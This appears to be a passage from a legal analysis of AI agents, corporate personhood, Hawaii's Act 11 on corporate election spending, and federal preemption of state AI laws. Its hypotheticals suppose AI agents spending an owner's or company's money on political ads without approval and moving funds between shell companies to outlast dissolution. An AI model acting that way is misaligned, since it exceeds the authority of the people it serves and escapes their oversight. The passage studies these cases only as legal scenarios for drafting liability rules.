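Chesterman's point about money is stronger than his point about opacity. It can also be very hard to trace a large company's decision to particular people, and in *New York Central* the Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability partly because punishing only individuals had not worked. But a company normally starts with assets that somebody has put into it, whereas the car would start with none. Chesterman would accept corporate forms for AI if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the rules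 that bind other companies. For the near term, he prefers to make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the analogy as a warning. In *Nexus* (2024), he notes that American corporations are already legal persons with rights to political speech, and asks what would stop incorporated AI systems from lobbying and donating money to expand their own rights. In a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he added that some countries treat rivers or gods as legal persons, but humans have always made the decisions for them, whereas an AI system could make its own.

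Harari and Chesterman both start from the fact that every existing artificial person has humans behind it. Chesterman concludes that the company is a poor model for AI, while Harari worries that AI systems could use the corporate form anyway. A statute declaring that AI is not a person would not stop them, because the company would be the legal person. If it survived in court, a law like Act 11 would stop the company's election spending whether humans or AI made its decisions. Act 11 therefore addresses this part of Harari's worry better than the statutes about AI do, although it does not restrict lobbying.

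### An AI agent that buys election advertisements

Suppose an AI agent spends $5,000 in 2028 on online ads against a candidate for mayor of Honolulu who wants to tax parcel deliveries. No court has applied Act 11 to an AI agent, so the analysis that follows is inferred from the Act's text.

If the agent belongs to a woman who gave it her own money and told it to help defeat the candidate, nobody has broken Act 11, because the Act does not restrict natural persons and the agent is only her instrument. Hawaii's other campaign-finance rules, such as those on disclosure, would apply as if she had bought the advertisements herself.

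Act 11 would not apply even if she had only told the agent to keep her delivery costs down and it had come up with the advertisements itself. In that case, it would be less clear whether anyone had spoken in the First Amendment sense. Justice Powell's reasoning in *Bellotti* suggests that this may not matter, because he considered the speech's value to voters rather than the speaker's identity. But the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

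Now suppose the online shop belongs to a Hawaii LLC, and the agent pays for the same advertisements from the LLC's account because the tax would hurt profits. The LLC has broken Act 11, because the purchase counts as the company's own and the Act doesn't require anyone to have intended it or known about it. The owner, who checks the accounts once a month, might not discover the purchase until after the election. The Act doesn't penalize the owner, but the state could suspend or dissolve the company.

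That threat should give the owner of a working shop a good reason to block the agent from making political payments, since a suspension would stop the shop's sales. But it hardly deters somebody who forms a company just to buy the advertisements, because that company has no business to suspend and Act 11 doesn't stop its founder from registering another one the next day.

Montana's penalty, the loss of limited liability and other charter privileges, has the same weakness. If a shell company pays for its advertisements in advance and has no other debts, its owner has nothing to fear from creditors. But if the wholesaler already had a $10 million claim against the Montana shop's company, a $500 advertisement bought by the agent might expose the shop's owner to the whole claim, depending on how courts treat earlier debts. That penalty would be far out of proportion to the violation, though it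 would give owners a strong reason to watch their agents.

In the last version, the buyer is an LLC with no human members, controlled by an AI system through Shawn Bayern's method. If a court accepted that such a company could exist, only the company, and no human, would have broken Act 11. Losing limited liability would not matter, because it would have no members to protect.

Dissolution would matter more, since the company needs its legal existence to hold a bank account. Whether the threat changed the agent's behaviour would depend on its goal. An agent trying to keep a shop in business for years might avoid the advertisements. An agent built to defeat the candidate would have no reason to keep the company alive after election day, and could move any remaining money to another company first. The state could still stop the agent from buying advertisements through the company if it froze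 the company's account before the money was gone. Hawaii could exclude a company formed in another state, but this would matter little if the company had come only to buy advertisements.

An agent might also have no company behind it, like Lopez's Lucy, which pays from its own wallet. Lucy is neither a natural person nor any of the organisations that Act 11 covers, so its purchase would probably not violate the Act. A non-personhood statute would confirm this gap. To close it, the legislature would have to attribute the purchase to whoever launched the agent, and the state would then have to find that person.

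### Drafting options for AI agents

A legislature could adapt several techniques from the corporate measures to companies run by AI, such as listing the powers a company has. Act 11 makes one exception to a broad grant of powers, but a statute for these companies could grant only the powers it lists, such as holding a bank account, trading in goods, hiring staff and being sued. The company could not fund campaigns or create subsidiaries unless the legislature added those powers, so legislators would not have to predict every harmful thing an agent might try.

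The objection to a narrow list of corporate powers is that American states tried this in the nineteenth century and gradually gave it up. Suppliers had to check what a company was allowed to do, and a party could escape a contract, as Pullman did, because the other company had lacked the power to make it. A legislature could prevent such escapes by letting unauthorised contracts stand and penalising the company. But an AI agent can still do things that its company has no legal power to do, so the list would need matching technical controls, such as a bank account that blocks certain payments. If the company had human owners, leaving political spending off the list would also revive the First Amendment dispute.

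Chesterman describes a narrower option that he calls functional recognition. In limited fields such as trading or logistics, AI systems could act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, and someone else would always be liable. For contracts this is close to existing law, so it would be easy to adopt but change little.

A statute can also make limited liability conditional, as Act 11 already does for political committees. A similar statute could give the owners of an AI-run company limited liability only while a named human accepted personal responsibility for the agent, or only while the company held enough capital or insurance.

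A requirement to hold insurance would be much safer in court than Hawaii's limit on corporate political spending. Challengers to the Hawaii law, Act 11, argue that the state is making companies give up free speech in exchange for a benefit. An insurance requirement takes away no comparable right, because companies have no constitutional right to leave injured third parties uncompensated.

The objection to requiring a responsible human is that owners could hire one. Somebody with no savings might lend their name for a monthly fee and go bankrupt after the first accident. An honest supervisor might take the blame for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The requirement would work better if the responsible human had to be the person who profits from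 the company, or had to carry insurance.

A capital requirement avoids that problem, but officials would have to set the right amount and stop owners from splitting a business to get around it.

Both conditions also require a definition of a company run by AI. If the test were whether a human approved each decision, the shop's owner could avoid the conditions by pressing "approve" every morning without reading anything. A simpler test would cover any company whose agent can spend more than a fixed amount without approval. It would include some companies that humans largely run, but that seems a minor drawback if all they have to do is buy insurance.

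The remaining technique is to *reach companies from other states*. Under Act 11, paying for a single election advertisement in Hawaii counts as doing business there. A liability statute could treat an AI agent's dealings with residents the same way. The company behind the agent would then have to register, name someone to receive lawsuits and carry the same insurance as local companies. This would help a wholesaler in Honolulu sue a shop in Ohio over a deal with the shop's agent.

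But the shop's agent might visit websites in all fifty states in an afternoon, and registering in each could cost a small shop more than it earns. The Constitution also limits what states can do. A state's courts usually can't hear a claim against an outside company unless the company aimed its activity at that state, and a company whose agent browses the whole web may not have aimed at any. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Pennsylvania could make companies that register there accept lawsuits over events elsewhere. But Justice Samuel Alito, who was in the majority, suggested that the rule might unlawfully burden interstate commerce.

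A state also can't easily remove limited liability from the owners of a Delaware company, because courts normally apply the law of the company's home state to that question. It can instead use its own tort law to make the company's owner or the AI agent's developer directly liable for harm to residents. It should not copy the clause that voids all of Act 11 if one foreign company wins in court, because an insurance rule that bound only local companies would still protect some victims.

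### What could override each set of laws

The First Amendment is the main threat to the corporate measures. For the AI rules, the larger threat is preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress cannot remove a First Amendment objection by passing a statute, but it can decide how far to preempt state law, and it can narrow or repeal that preemption or set it to expire.

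The legal threats to the corporate measures and the AI rules overlap somewhat. Federal campaign-finance law might override Montana's initiative for congressional and presidential races, and the First Amendment might protect a developer from a state rule about what its chatbot says. A rule that makes somebody pay when an agent sends 5,000 requests a minute is much less exposed to a free-speech claim, because it concerns what the agent did rather than what it said.

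President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), called for one national standard instead of fifty state ones. It directed the attorney general to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband money. The order asked for draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. Liability rules are not among these exceptions, though the order left room to add others.

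A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point at each stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. One ground the order suggests is that states are regulating commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made this argument much weaker in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states.

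On 20 March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended to Congress that states keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and be able to enforce them against AI companies. States would not be allowed to regulate AI development or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) notes that the framework isn't binding and that the third parties could include businesses and consumers who use an AI system.

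If Congress enacted that provision and courts read "penalize" to include damages, the firm that built the shop's agent might escape liability whenever the shop itself had acted unlawfully. The wholesaler might then be able to recover only from the company with $50,000. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive as a general law, but a special rule of strict liability for AI developers might not.

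Courts sometimes treat lawsuits as state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding requirements for certain approved medical devices also blocked an injured patient's claims for negligence and strict liability. California's AB 316 is harder to classify, because it mentions AI but only removes a defense in ordinary cases. The non-personhood statutes are probably safe from preemption, since they impose no duties on developers.

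Congress has not yet enacted any of this. The administration announced the task force on 9 January, but the Commerce Department missed its March deadline for listing state laws, according to Crossan and colleagues, who wrote later that month. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

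The pressure may have influenced Colorado. The executive order had singled out the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court decided those cases, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. Other states kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Fewer laws are at stake than the administration suggests. Hayden examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in twelve states, regulated AI developers or the people and businesses that use their systems.

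In Congress, the leading House proposal has become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, as well as rules for businesses and individuals that use AI. In November, Trahan's office proposed to narrow it further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

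The FRONTIER Act would not change most of the liability rules. It covers catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so the wholesaler's $10 million loss would be too small to qualify. The Act relies on government orders and penalties, and its summary mentions no compensation for victims.

Broader proposals could affect victims more. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a federal duty of care and override state AI laws. If victims could not sue under the federal duty, they might lose a state claim without gaining a federal one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls another draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make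 it do more harm than good as written.

The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and does not appear to have passed the House by early December. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
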